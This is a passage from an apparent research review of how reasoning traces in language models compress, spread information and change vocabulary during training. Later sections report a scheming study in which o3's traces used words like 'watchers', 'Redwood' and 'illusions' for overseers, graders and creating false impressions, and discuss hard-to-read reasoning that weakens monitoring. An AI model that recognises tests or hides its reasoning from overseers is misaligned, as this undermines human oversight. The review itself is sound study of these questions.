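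| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Researchers added blank symbols and training gave them uses | 1,671 → 144 | 92.6% → 90.8% |
| CLSR | Models invented notations on request | 878 → 257 | 87.2% → 86.8% |
| ORION | Researchers designed a format | 2,545 → 301 | 77% → 75% |

On problems of this difficulty, these models can reason accurately in forms shorter than prose. If a model keeps writing prose under a length penalty, a lack of shorter alternatives can't be the reason.

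But each method included help that ordinary outcome-based training doesn't provide, such as new tokens, rewritten examples or a direct request for a notation. Short codes did much worse when researchers withheld some of that help. With reinforcement learning alone, the model using abstract symbols scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original model's 82.4%. Even after learning a compact format, ORION's model stopped using it when it had room for prose.

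In a comparison closer to ordinary training, ORION also gave the original model the same small bonus for shorter correct answers, without teaching it the format. Its MATH-500 traces shrank from 2,545 tokens to 1,017 with no loss of accuracy, but this was still more than three times the 301 tokens reached with the format. On AIME 2024, its traces shrank only from 7,481 tokens to 6,510. The comparison isn't exact, because this run had a limit of 8,000 tokens, but it fits the argument that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already writes, so it can fail to find a much shorter code even when that code would earn more reward.

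Like the length-penalty experiments, these studies used small models and short training runs, and ORION's reward put little pressure on length. The results therefore make a spontaneous private code less likely but don't rule it out.

They also suggest that a code can be short and still readable to people. Anyone who knows algebra can follow most of an ORION trace, and supertokens expand into ordinary phrases. Only the abstract symbols give a human reader no clue to their meaning, and they needed the most elaborate training. A developer could still introduce such a code on purpose to save money, and a later model trained on the resulting traces would start out with it. This is an easier way to get unreadable reasoning than relying on a length penalty.

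## Whether information is spread evenly in reasoning traces

Uniform information density is supposed to help the listener. Gwak and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace has no outside listener, which would explain why the traces that reached correct answers in their experiments were often uneven. People don't spread information perfectly evenly either, so this section covers the human evidence first.

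### Evenness in human language

Much of the evidence comes from the optional word "that". Levy and Jaeger, in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, examined 3,452 relative clauses from spontaneous American speech, such as "How big is the family (that) you cook for?" Without "that", the word "you" has to signal that a relative clause has begun and also serve as its subject. Its surprisal is the sum of the two parts:

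$$-\log_2 p(\text{you}) = -\log_2 p(\text{clause}) - \log_2 p(\text{you} \mid \text{clause}),$$

where every probability also depends on the preceding words. If the speaker says "that", the clause's own surprisal moves to the extra word.

Suppose "you" carries 2 bits once the listener knows that a clause has begun, and the clause carries 3 bits if it is unexpected and 1 bit if it is expected. The table applies the effort formula for uniform information density, with an exponent of 2 and a fixed amount of 6 per word. It leaves out the small amount of information in the choice to say "that".

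| | Without "that" | With "that" |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected clause | 5² + 6 = 31 | 3² + 2² + 12 = 25 |
| Expected clause | 3² + 6 = 15 | 1² + 2² + 12 = 17 |

A speaker who minimizes this total says "that" before the unexpected clause and omits it before the expected one. Levy and Jaeger found the same tendency in real speech. They removed every optional "that" from a copy of the conversations and used this copy to estimate how surprising each clause's first word would be without "that" before it. Speakers had said "that" more often where the estimate was high. In a separate analysis, the clause's predictability still mattered after they controlled for its length, speech rate, disfluency and other factors.

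Hao and Kaiser (2025), in *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction*, confirmed the tendency in 51,276 clauses of another type, as in "The boss complained (that) they were crazy". They also cite two exceptions from other languages. Dutch speakers lengthen certain linking sounds inside compound words when the sounds are more predictable, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Mandarin speakers' choice between specific and general classifiers, which are words used with nouns when counting, fits a rival theory better. In that theory, speakers use whatever words come to mind soonest. An optional word such as "that" would then give the speaker time to find the next word, much as an extra token gives a model another pass through the network.

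The listener-based explanation also requires effort to rise faster than surprisal, that is, in proportion to surprisal raised to an exponent above 1. Meister and colleagues tested this on four sets of English reading times and two sets of judgments of sentence acceptability. For reading times, exponents slightly above 1 often fitted at least as well as 1, but never significantly better. For acceptability, they fitted significantly better with every language model used to estimate surprisal except the simplest.

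They then compared several definitions of evenness. On one set of acceptability judgments, the distance of each word's surprisal from the average for English improved their measure of fit by 5.64 units. The distance from the sentence's own average improved it by 1.86, and the difference in surprisal between neighbouring words improved it by 1.44. The results for reading times were less clear, but the difference between neighbouring words again did worst. A steady overall rate apparently matters more to readers than smooth transitions between words.

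The rate of information isn't perfectly steady over a long text. In *Surprise! Uniform information density isn't the whole story* (2024), Eleftheria Tsipidi and colleagues studied how surprisal rises and falls in long texts. In *The Density of Thought* (2026), Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues summarize the result as showing that speakers put more information into the high points of a discourse and less into its transitions. Meister and colleagues point out that good prose mixes short, dense sentences with longer ones, and that this may make it easier to read.

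An uneven trace may therefore still resemble human writing. Gwak and colleagues compared traces with the hypothesis's predictions and didn't measure any human text. A person's rough work on the same competition problem might be similarly uneven.

### Picking traces by their evenness

Gwak and colleagues started from the average entropy of each step and rescaled each trace so that its lowest step had the value 0 and its highest the value 1. If $h_i$ is the average entropy of step $i$, the rescaled value is

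$$d_i = \frac{h_i - h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}.$$

They measure global unevenness as the variance of these values over the whole trace, and local unevenness as the number of sudden jumps. A change from one step to the next counts as a jump if it is more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. For example, if the changes average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.1, a rise of 0.35 is a jump and a rise of 0.25 is not.

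The main experiment used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems. Each model answered each problem five times, and the researchers selected one of the five traces by its score. Since all five traces address the same problem, differences in difficulty can't explain why some succeed. The table gives the accuracy of the selected traces, averaged over three runs.

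| Model and problem set | All traces | Fewest jumps | Most jumps | Highest variance | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 40% | 53% | 27% | 52% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BRUMO 2025 | 54% | 56% | 39% | 64% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, HMMT 2025 | 24% | 30% | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MinervaMath | 30% | 31% | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 33% | 39% | 36% | 37% | 27% |
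| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, BRUMO 2025 | 40% | 44% | 36% | 36% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, HMMT 2025 | 20% | 24% | 20% | 18% | 27% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MinervaMath | 23% | 23% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67% | 69% | 63% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, BRUMO 2025 | 68% | 70% | 63% | 61% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 43% | 48% | 40% | 47% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, MinervaMath | 34% | 34% | 34% | 33% | 34% |

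The result for jumps is consistent. Traces with the fewest jumps were more accurate than those with the most in 10 of the 12 rows and tied in the other two. The result for variance is much weaker. Uneven traces did better in seven rows and worse in five, including three of the Llama model's four rows. On HMMT, that model's uneven traces were right 18% of the time and its even ones 27%. Its uneven traces did better only on AIME, and that difference comes from a single run in which they scored 40% and the even ones 10%. In the other two runs, the two scores were the same.

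The pattern is more consistent outside mathematics. Gwak and colleagues tested the two R1-Distill models on graduate-level science questions and on two kinds of question from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Low jump counts and high variance were each associated with higher accuracy in all six comparisons. The largest accuracy gap between high-variance and low-variance traces was on the LSAT's logic games, where the Qwen-based model scored 62% with high-variance traces and 46% with low-variance ones.

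They conclude from these results that a combination of local evenness and global unevenness best predicts success. But they selected traces by one score at a time, so they didn't test the combination. They also report that their scores beat other ways of choosing a trace on every benchmark, but for Qwen3-8B, an existing confidence score called self-certainty reached 71% on BRUMO and 50% on HMMT, slightly above both of theirs.

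The three competitions have only 30 problems each, so the gap between 53% and 33% on AIME is six questions. Suppose the two ways of selecting a trace disagreed on ten questions, with one right on eight and the other on two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The repeated runs help less than they should, because two of the three AIME runs for this model have identical figures for every selection method and may not be independent.

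The effect of variance also differed between versions of the research. In a shorter early version, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025), Qwen3-8B's uneven traces scored 34.2% on MinervaMath and its even traces scored 32.2%. In the longer version, the even traces scored slightly higher. The early version reported only "mixed effects" for local evenness, which later became the more reliable of the two findings.

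### What the scores measure

Variance ignores the order of the steps, and rescaling hides how large the differences were, so a high variance doesn't show that a trace went through phases of exploring, consolidating and committing to an answer. The table gives the variance after rescaling for some invented traces of 100 steps.

| Entropy of the steps | Variance after rescaling |
|---|---|
| One step at 3 bits, all the others at 0.5 | 0.01 |
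| Steady fall from 2 bits to 0 | 0.085 |
| Steady fall from 0.31 bits to 0.30 | 0.085 |
| First half at 2 bits, second half at 0 | 0.25 |
| Alternating between 2 bits and 0 | 0.25 |

The trace with one enormous spike counts as the most even, because the spike stretches the scale and squeezes the other steps together. This may be why "globally even" traces did badly for some models, since Gwak and colleagues saw occasional sharp spikes in incorrect traces. An almost flat trace gets the same score as one that falls from 2 bits to zero. Rescaling also removes the trace's average rate of information, which Meister and colleagues found to matter most to readers.

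Both scores also depend on length. The number of jumps is a count, so a trace of 500 steps will usually have more than a trace of 100. Variance tends to fall with length, because the highest and lowest entropies tend to lie further apart in longer traces, and rescaling divides by that distance. If the entropies were random draws from a bell curve, the variance after rescaling would be about 0.040 for 100 steps and 0.027 for 500.

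Picking the trace with the fewest jumps or the highest variance therefore tends to pick a short one. *Implicit Compression Regularization* reports that, early in training with a length penalty, shorter responses tend to be the correct ones, so length could explain part of the result. Gwak and colleagues didn't compare their scores with choosing the shortest trace. Some of the wrong traces they inspected were short, so choosing the shortest would not always work.

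They checked whether the results depend on how they cut traces into steps. With steps of 2,048 tokens, uneven traces did better in eight of nine comparisons. However, steps this long leave only a few in each trace, which makes the effect of trace length stronger. For example, a trace with only two steps always gets the maximum variance of 0.25.

The same check is uninformative about jumps, because selecting the traces with the fewest jumps and selecting those with the most gave identical accuracy in all nine cases. Most traces probably tied at zero jumps. No number in a set of ten or fewer can be more than three standard deviations from the set's average, and a trace needs at least 12 steps, or more than 22,500 tokens, to contain a jump.

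When the researchers split traces at words such as "Wait" and "But", the advantage of high variance largely disappeared. Uneven traces did better in four comparisons and worse in three, with two ties. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the original result reversed, as uneven traces scored 27% and even ones scored 43%. Traces with low jump counts still did better in seven of nine comparisons.

### Entropy and surprisal

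The hypothesis about human language concerns surprisal, not entropy, although some studies use both. *That's Optional* (2024), for example, uses both to study "that" in written English. If a model draws tokens from its own probabilities, surprisal equals entropy on average.

Gwak and colleagues drew tokens at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens even more probable. In the earlier example with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, but tokens drawn at this temperature have an average surprisal of only 1.47 bits under the original probabilities. This gap between entropy and surprisal is larger where the model is more undecided, so entropy exaggerates how uneven the text is for a reader. The researchers also tried a measure based on the probability of the chosen tokens, but preferred entropy partly because it separated good traces from bad ones more clearly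 on AIME 2025. Choosing the measure this way makes the AIME results look somewhat stronger than they would on fresh problems.

Kalhan and colleagues measured surprisal instead. They gave six models 60 school mathematics problems and, after the same kind of rescaling, compared the variance of the steps' surprisal in right and wrong solutions. They report that evenly spread surprisal predicts correct answers in conventionally trained models, while unevenly spread surprisal predicts them in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

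Their own figures don't support this reversal. They define the gap as the variance of correct solutions minus that of incorrect ones, so a positive gap means correct solutions were less even. The gap was +0.020 for the conventional model that supposedly shows the preference for evenness, and +0.013 and +0.014 for the two R1-based models. It was negative for the other three conventional models, though close to zero for two of them. If the signs in the table are right, the R1-based models fit the finding of Gwak and colleagues, but the evidence is slight, since the larger of the two got only 14 problems wrong.

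They also tried to change the density directly by inserting a corrective phrase in the middle of the reasoning, and one model's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 8.3%. They take this to mean that the pattern of density is essential to the reasoning. But inserting a phrase in the middle of a calculation could cause errors regardless of how the phrase affects density.

### Asking the model to address a listener

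If information is spread evenly to help the listener, a model told to address a listener should produce more even traces. Gwak and colleagues tested this by asking two models to answer AIME questions "as if you are explaining it to a listener" and comparing the results with those from a plain request for an answer.

The variance rose by about 6% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers describe this as an increase in "global UID", which sounds like greater evenness, but in their figure caption they write "higher global variance". Jumps became rarer, by about 29% and 18% respectively. Only the fall in jumps fits the researchers' account of listeners, although they present the experiment as support for it. According to that account, human communication favours global evenness, so the variance should have fallen.

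Shorter traces would produce both changes. Suppose a trace has 300 steps with random entropies, and the new prompt reduces the number of steps by the same percentage as the number of jumps. The bell-curve calculation then gives a rise in variance of about 8% for Qwen3-8B, which is close to the reported rise, and about 5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is about half the reported rise. The researchers don't report trace lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

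Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% for Qwen3-8B and from 41% to 37% for the other model. The researchers take this as a sign that explaining and reasoning have different aims. Each model gave three answers to each of 30 questions, so the drop is about four answers out of 90, which could easily be chance. If the drop is real, it is also evidence against using the scores as a guide to producing good reasoning, because the models did slightly worse even though the prompt gave their traces fewer jumps and higher variance, both supposed marks of success.

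### Falling entropy as a sign of progress

Gwak and colleagues saw entropy eventually fall almost to zero in correct AIME traces but not in incorrect ones, and later studies support this contrast. *ERR+* (2026) reports that token entropy keeps falling in correct traces after an initial period of exploration, but stays high in incorrect ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares successful and failed traces from 12 models after reinforcement learning. Failed traces had higher entropy in all 12, even when the comparison was limited to questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The difference was statistically clear in 10 models.

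*InfoDensity* (2026) found exceptions when it examined five models on four sets of mathematics problems. In three of the models, entropy also fell in incorrect traces, though generally more slowly than in correct ones. The change at any single step was too noisy to show whether that step was correct.

The simplest explanation is that entropy falls because the model has found the answer. The remaining text is then easy to predict, since it mostly checks and restates the result. A model that hasn't found the answer still has many ways to continue. A correct trace would therefore be uneven over its whole length because it has an uncertain part and a settled part, regardless of whether spreading information evenly helps or hurts. Human solutions would probably show the same pattern.

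*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures this progress more directly. It interrupts a trace after each step, has the model finish it several times and calculates the entropy of the final answers. If five attempts give 42, 42, 42, 17 and 9, the entropy is 1.37 bits. If all five give 42, it is zero. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high when the entropy fell at every step as when it did not. The total fall was almost unrelated to correctness. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, confirmed the finding about the steady fall for three models and two benchmarks.

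The original study also compares its measure with length, which the research on evenness does not do. Keeping only the traces in which entropy fell steadily, about three quarters of them, raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, while filtering by length raised it by 2.6 points. Length is therefore informative but doesn't explain the whole effect in that setting. However, this kind of entropy measures uncertainty about the answer, not the wording, so it can fall steadily in a trace whose tokens are equally predictable throughout.

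### Tokens that decide the direction

Averaging over steps hides a much greater unevenness between tokens. Most tokens are nearly certain, including those that continue a stock phrase, and a few are choices, such as whether to continue with a method or try another. If a ten-token step has one choice worth 2 bits and the rest is certain, its average is 0.2 bits per token. In a 100-token step, the same choice gives an average of 0.02. A trace can therefore be smooth from step to step and still have sharp peaks within steps.

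These peaks matter for reinforcement learning, which normally credits every token of an output equally. According to *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) instead trained models only on the tokens with the highest entropy, after finding that the direction of a solution depends on a small fraction of positions, where the model gives substantial probability to two or more continuations.

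The reason is partly mathematical. A model turns a score for each token into a probability, and training changes the scores. The push on the score of the token the model wrote is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%, or 50 times smaller. Nearly certain tokens therefore contribute little to learning even when they receive full credit, so discarding them loses less than you would expect from how many there are.

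Later work supports the broad finding. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that about 25% of tokens in its training data had high entropy. Successful and failed traces looked almost identical in their low-entropy tokens, but among high-entropy tokens, failed traces had more of the most uncertain ones. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) likewise cites research in which uncertainty in successful traces was concentrated at a few forks and fell afterwards.

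The main objection is to using entropy to find the forks. *Margin-Guided Token Credit* argues that entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, not how close the decision is. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 92% and divides the other 8% equally among 1,000 tokens. The entropy is 1.2 bits, though the next token is hardly in doubt. If the model instead gives two tokens 50% each, the entropy is lower, at 1 bit, even though the decision could not be closer.

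*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore uses the gap between the two highest probabilities. A gap of 0.9 or more, as in the example with 92%, gives a token the lowest credit score, and a gap of 0.3 or less gives it the highest. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) uses a different measure of how a token's distribution stands out, and reports substantial gains from training on only the top 10% of tokens. Both methods treat a minority of tokens as the most important, as the earlier work did, but they differ in which tokens they select.

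The unevenness between tokens contrasts with the hypothesis more directly than the variance between steps does, because the hypothesis is usually about words. But it doesn't show that traces differ from human language, since human sentences also mix predictable words with surprising ones, and "that" only modestly smooths the peaks. A fair test would compare traces with people's working on the same problems, using the same language model to estimate surprisal for both.

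### Density during training

Picking out a finished model's correct traces doesn't show how training changed its traces. Outcome-based training makes correct outputs more likely, so it might also make any feature that correlates with correctness more common, including an uneven information profile. But two of the three models in Gwak and colleagues' main experiment, the R1-Distill models, learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they could have inherited their profile from it.

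Some developers may also impose an uneven profile. *ETR* (2026) proposes a reward for traces in which entropy falls from step to step, and *InfoDensity* rewards a fast fall to a low level. *InfoDensity* calls a trace "information-dense" if it resolves uncertainty quickly, not if it has many bits per token. Researchers can't use models trained with such rewards to learn which profile a reward for correct answers alone would favour. But they could help test whether the uneven profile is useful by training a matching model to keep its entropy flat and comparing the two models' accuracy.

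A study of training itself would need traces from many checkpoints. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) collected such traces, using the same problems at 20 checkpoints in each of its main training runs. One run on mathematics produced 320,000 traces. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify sudden changes of approach in the traces, but did not measure information density.

Anyone who rescored such traces would have to separate evenness from the overall level of entropy. If training halved the entropy of every step, the ordinary variance would fall to a quarter, which would look like a move towards evenness. The variance after rescaling would stay the same, but it depends on the length of the trace, which changes during training. Dividing the standard deviation by the average works better because the result doesn't change when all the values halve and depends much less on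 the number of steps. As with the earlier predictions about density, the surprisal should come from a frozen copy of the starting model.

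## How the vocabulary of traces changes during training

Developers rarely publish traces from different stages of training, but DeepSeek and OpenAI have both described how the wording of traces changed during a run. A new word could save tokens, carry more information per token, or do neither. The shorthand view is right only if new words save tokens, but words can also spread through drift without having any advantage.

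### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to mix English and Chinese within a single trace. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's training text, which covers several languages but especially those two. In the later training of R1, mixing was most noticeable when the questions came in several languages.

R1-Zero also suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered its work. In one trace, "Wait, wait. Wait." comes just before the model goes back over an equation from the beginning. The word kept its ordinary meaning and made the trace longer, so it spread because the step it introduces is useful. R1-Zero had no length penalty, so its reward gave it no reason to mix languages to save tokens.

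DeepSeek's training also did little to tie the model to its original vocabulary. The reward included a small penalty for diverging from a reference model's probabilities, but every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model being trained. For the last 400 of the 10,400 steps, the reference was therefore a version that had already been trained for 10,000 steps. Such a penalty can slow changes in vocabulary but can't stop them from accumulating.

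For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the target language, directly to the rest of the reward. In a trace of 1,000 words, each foreign word lowers this reward by 0.001. If the word saves two tokens under a length penalty of 0.0001 per token, the saving adds back 0.0002, a fifth of the loss. Because the language reward is a share, the loss per foreign word shrinks as the trace gets longer, while the saving stays the same. In this example, foreign words increase the total reward once a trace is longer than 5,000 words.

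DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, still writes a little Chinese. In one trace, 至少 replaces "is at least". If the tokenizer has a single token for the Chinese word, this saves two tokens, so length pressure could have helped such substitutions survive in long traces. Length pressure can't explain where they came from, though, since R1-Zero mixed languages without it.

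### Whether mixing languages helps

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares models at different stages of development and identifies reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the main trigger for mixing English and Chinese. On MATH-500, responses were significantly more accurate when the model could mix the two languages than when the software blocked all tokens outside one language. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages would help. Responses guided by its predictions were also more accurate than single-language responses.

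The paper's conclusion that mixing is "a deliberate strategy" goes further than the evidence. Blocking tokens forces a model to continue with words it assigns lower probability, which could cause errors even if neither language were better for reasoning, just as banning the word "so" might. The classifier result has the same weakness, because the comparison was again with single-language responses. Training a model to stay in one language is a fairer test, because the model can adapt. DeepSeek did this with R1 and saw only a slight loss of performance.

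Mixing also increases with difficulty. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measures it with an entropy that is zero for a trace in one language and rises as the text divides more evenly between languages. Average entropy rose from elementary to high-school to college subjects. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, probably because training rewards the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. Difficulty itself may not be the cause of the mixing, because harder questions also tend to get longer traces, and DeepSeek-V3.2's style becomes less careful as a trace goes on.

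The evidence from *x1* (2026) is weaker still. The paper compares a model trained to choose the language it thinks in with its starting version, and groups responses by whether language mixing increased or decreased. On competition mathematics in several languages, the net gain in correct answers was 0.85% where mixing increased and 0.11% where it decreased. On simpler school problems, the gains were 0.26% and 0.21%, a difference of about one answer in a set of 2,500. These are also only correlations, since nobody controlled how much the model mixed languages.

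Some language mixing comes from the training examples. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests s1, a model fine-tuned on reasoning in English, on questions in other languages. At least 92.5% of the sentences in its traces were entirely in English. Most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question in the original language and then discussed it in English. The English fine-tuning examples already contained this pattern, and the model carried it over to other languages. Quoting the question adds tokens but no new information, though it may help the model to have the phrase next to the reasoning about it.

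The amount of mixing can also differ sharply from one model to the next. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures exclude any switches into languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as French or Spanish.

Even a large increase like this leaves little room for a gain in efficiency. If each of the 55 tokens saved two English ones, the trace would be about 1% shorter. The choice of script could carry at most about 0.05 bits per token, compared with the average entropy of 1.27 bits that Zhao and colleagues measured in other models' traces. Apollo found that the foreign words often replaced English ones that would have made sense in the same place, which suggests that many of them did not express an idea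 more exactly than English could. Apollo also found that they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. This looks more like a fault, or a harmless habit, than a better code.

### Words that became thousands of times more common

In a 2025 study of scheming, Schoen and other researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI compared the words in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 with web text from around 2017. The word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces. At that ratio, a word that appears once in ten million words of web text would appear six times in every thousand words in the traces. The unusual words were even more common on difficult science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they were not specific to those tests. Their use rose from almost nothing during reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, before the safety training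 that Schoen blames for most of the long runs of repeated words.

Ignoring context, a word that is 60,000 times as common in the traces as in web text has about 16 bits more surprisal under web-text frequencies than under trace frequencies, because $\log_2 60{,}000 \approx 15.9$. If a frozen copy of the model from before the training assigns words probabilities close to their web-text frequencies, a trace containing the word will look very dense when measured with that copy. The trained model gives the word a higher probability, so the word carries much less information under that model. High surprisal under the frozen copy can therefore reflect strange wording rather than extra content.

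Schoen has tried to work out the meanings of "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade", which all became much more frequent during training. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("People find it harder and harder to understand AI"; Techno 之王, 2026) summarizes a podcast interview in which Schoen discussed these words. Schoen estimates that they are close to their English meanings about a third of the time and too vague to interpret the rest of the time.

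In one of the clearer cases, the model tends to use "craft" for turning its reasoning into a message for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". This is narrower than the usual meaning, but "write" would be just as short. "Illusions" sometimes seems to mean creating a false impression. At other times it has no apparent meaning, as when "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem and the model then continued the calculation. If those words served no purpose, leaving them out would have saved tokens.

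The estimate of one third depends on one person's reading. The model might use a word consistently in a way that Schoen couldn't recognize. Researchers could test this by deleting the vague uses, or replacing them with other words of the same length in tokens, and letting the model continue. If accuracy fell when they deleted the words but not when they replaced them, the model would be benefiting from the extra passes through the network rather than from the words' meanings.

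### Familiar words with new meanings

A word's meaning can change during training without the change being obvious. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They classified the uses of each word in five test scenarios by whether it referred to something inside or outside the story. In a story about a water treatment plant, for example, "watchers" could mean the plant's inspectors or whoever was scoring the model's output. The words were rare early in training but later became more frequent, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the story.

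Word counts alone can miss most of a change in meaning. Suppose a word appears 10 times in a sample of early traces, twice with the new meaning, and 30 times in a later sample, 24 of them with the new meaning. The word is three times as common, but the new meaning is 12 times as common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find these words, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to notice.

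The table lists words with unusual meanings from both accounts, along with "autop", which Schoen has described separately.

| Word | What it tends to mean in the traces | An ordinary alternative |
|---|---|---|
| watchers | People or programs that oversee the model, outside the story | overseers |
| scoreboard, aggregator | Whatever produces the model's score | grader |
| Redwood | Almost anything to do with AI safety or testing | test |
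| craft | Turn the reasoning into an answer for the user | write |
| Myself | The particular copy of the model that is running | I |
| autop | Automated testing or grading software | test harness |

Most of these words are no shorter than the alternatives. "Autop" comes closest to an abbreviation, and its use also rose from near zero during training. Schoen guesses that it comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically. "Autop" has fewer letters than "test harness", but if the tokenizer splits it into "auto" and "p", it takes two tokens, probably the same number as "test harness".

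"Redwood" has become broader in meaning rather than shorter. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized a test but wrongly attributed it to another organization, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the word was more common than "OpenAI", at up to 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens. If one word covers eight equally likely meanings, it carries less information than eight separate words would, and the context has to supply the missing three bits.

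In Zipf's theory, a speaker saves effort by using one broad word in place of several narrower ones. A network doesn't, because the separate words are already in its vocabulary and many of them are just as short. Drift explains the change more easily, since the model could use the broad word without producing worse answers, and so nothing in training corrected it.

There is also no sign that the new vocabulary made the traces shorter. In the treatment plant scenario, the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant during training while references to oversight became much more common, so longer traces don't explain the increase there. The new vocabulary could still have shortened the wording slightly if the model filled the space with other reasoning.

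### Scores for illegibility

Jozdien's study had GPT-4o score each trace for illegibility, because a list of odd words can't measure how hard a whole trace is to follow. Higher scores mean the text is harder to understand. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained to imitate R1 averaged about 3.3. The difference between R1-Zero and R1 is surprisingly small, given that DeepSeek took several steps to make R1 readable.

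The rerun in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* makes that comparison doubtful. The share of R1's traces scoring at least 5 fell from 34.9% with the original host to 0.5% with the new one, and the share scoring at least 7 fell from 20.3% to zero. The gibberish was gone, but a third of the new traces still scored 3 or more, so R1's reasoning was not perfectly clear. The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't show whether R1-Zero's score had the same problem. Jozdien also mentions that the grader scored some readable traces too high because they were hard to follow.

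Jozdien also tested whether illegible text helps a model answer correctly, by generating 100 responses to each of 100 questions and comparing their legibility with their accuracy. Overall, the two were almost unrelated, though on many individual questions the more legible responses were either more or less accurate. Some of those differences must be due to chance. If a model is right half the time and the 100 responses divide evenly into legible and illegible ones, a gap of 20 percentage points or more will appear by chance on about five questions in 100.

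The disagreement about this evidence is partly about what "help" means, since illegible text could be worse than clear reasoning but better than none. nostalgebrist compared it with clear reasoning and found that the new host's readable traces led to fewer wrong answers on the same questions. Neither the rerun nor the test with 100 responses shows what happens if someone removes the illegible text and lets the model continue.

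Jozdien has suggested that the odd words help indirectly, perhaps because each one gives the network another pass to compute. They would then work like the dots in the filler experiments. Such words would lengthen the trace, and their wording would carry no information the model needed. A developer might lose little accuracy by replacing them with dots or with ordinary filler such as "let me think".

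### What a new model learns from an old one

Odd words from one model's traces can reappear in later models. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and the new models may inherit problems in the old ones' traces. Excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "marinade" and "illusions", two of o3's characteristic words. These models may have inherited the words this way, but a shared base model or similar reinforcement learning could also explain the overlap.

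Copying other models can keep a word in use, but it doesn't explain a sudden increase. If GPT-5.3-Codex learned its style from models like GPT-5, its share of non-Latin tokens should have been near 0.016%. The actual share was 34 times as large, which suggests either different training examples or a change during the model's own training. Rewards for a model's final answers can also affect the style of its traces, according to Redwood Research, so a model might keep ordinary English in its traces because it is rewarded for ordinary English in its answers.

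In iterated learning experiments, one person learns an artificial language, and that person's attempts to use it become the lessons for the next person. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith published the best-known experiment in 2008, using languages that had names for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each person studied about half of the names and then had to name all the pictures. After ten people, the languages had become much easier to learn.

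The languages at first became easier to remember by losing words. People ended up using one name for many different pictures, which made the language nearly useless for telling the pictures apart. In a second experiment, the researchers removed most of the ambiguous names before passing the language on. The languages then developed a structure in which separate parts of a word stood for colour, shape and movement. This structure appeared only when the languages had to keep meanings distinct as well as be learned.

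"Redwood" resembles the ambiguous names from the first experiment. The reward for a correct answer can filter out such words, as the researchers did, but only when confusing two meanings leads to a wrong answer. An ambiguous word passes this filter if the surrounding text makes its meaning clear to the model. Training the next model only on successful traces wouldn't remove the ambiguity either, so developers would also have to select for legibility.

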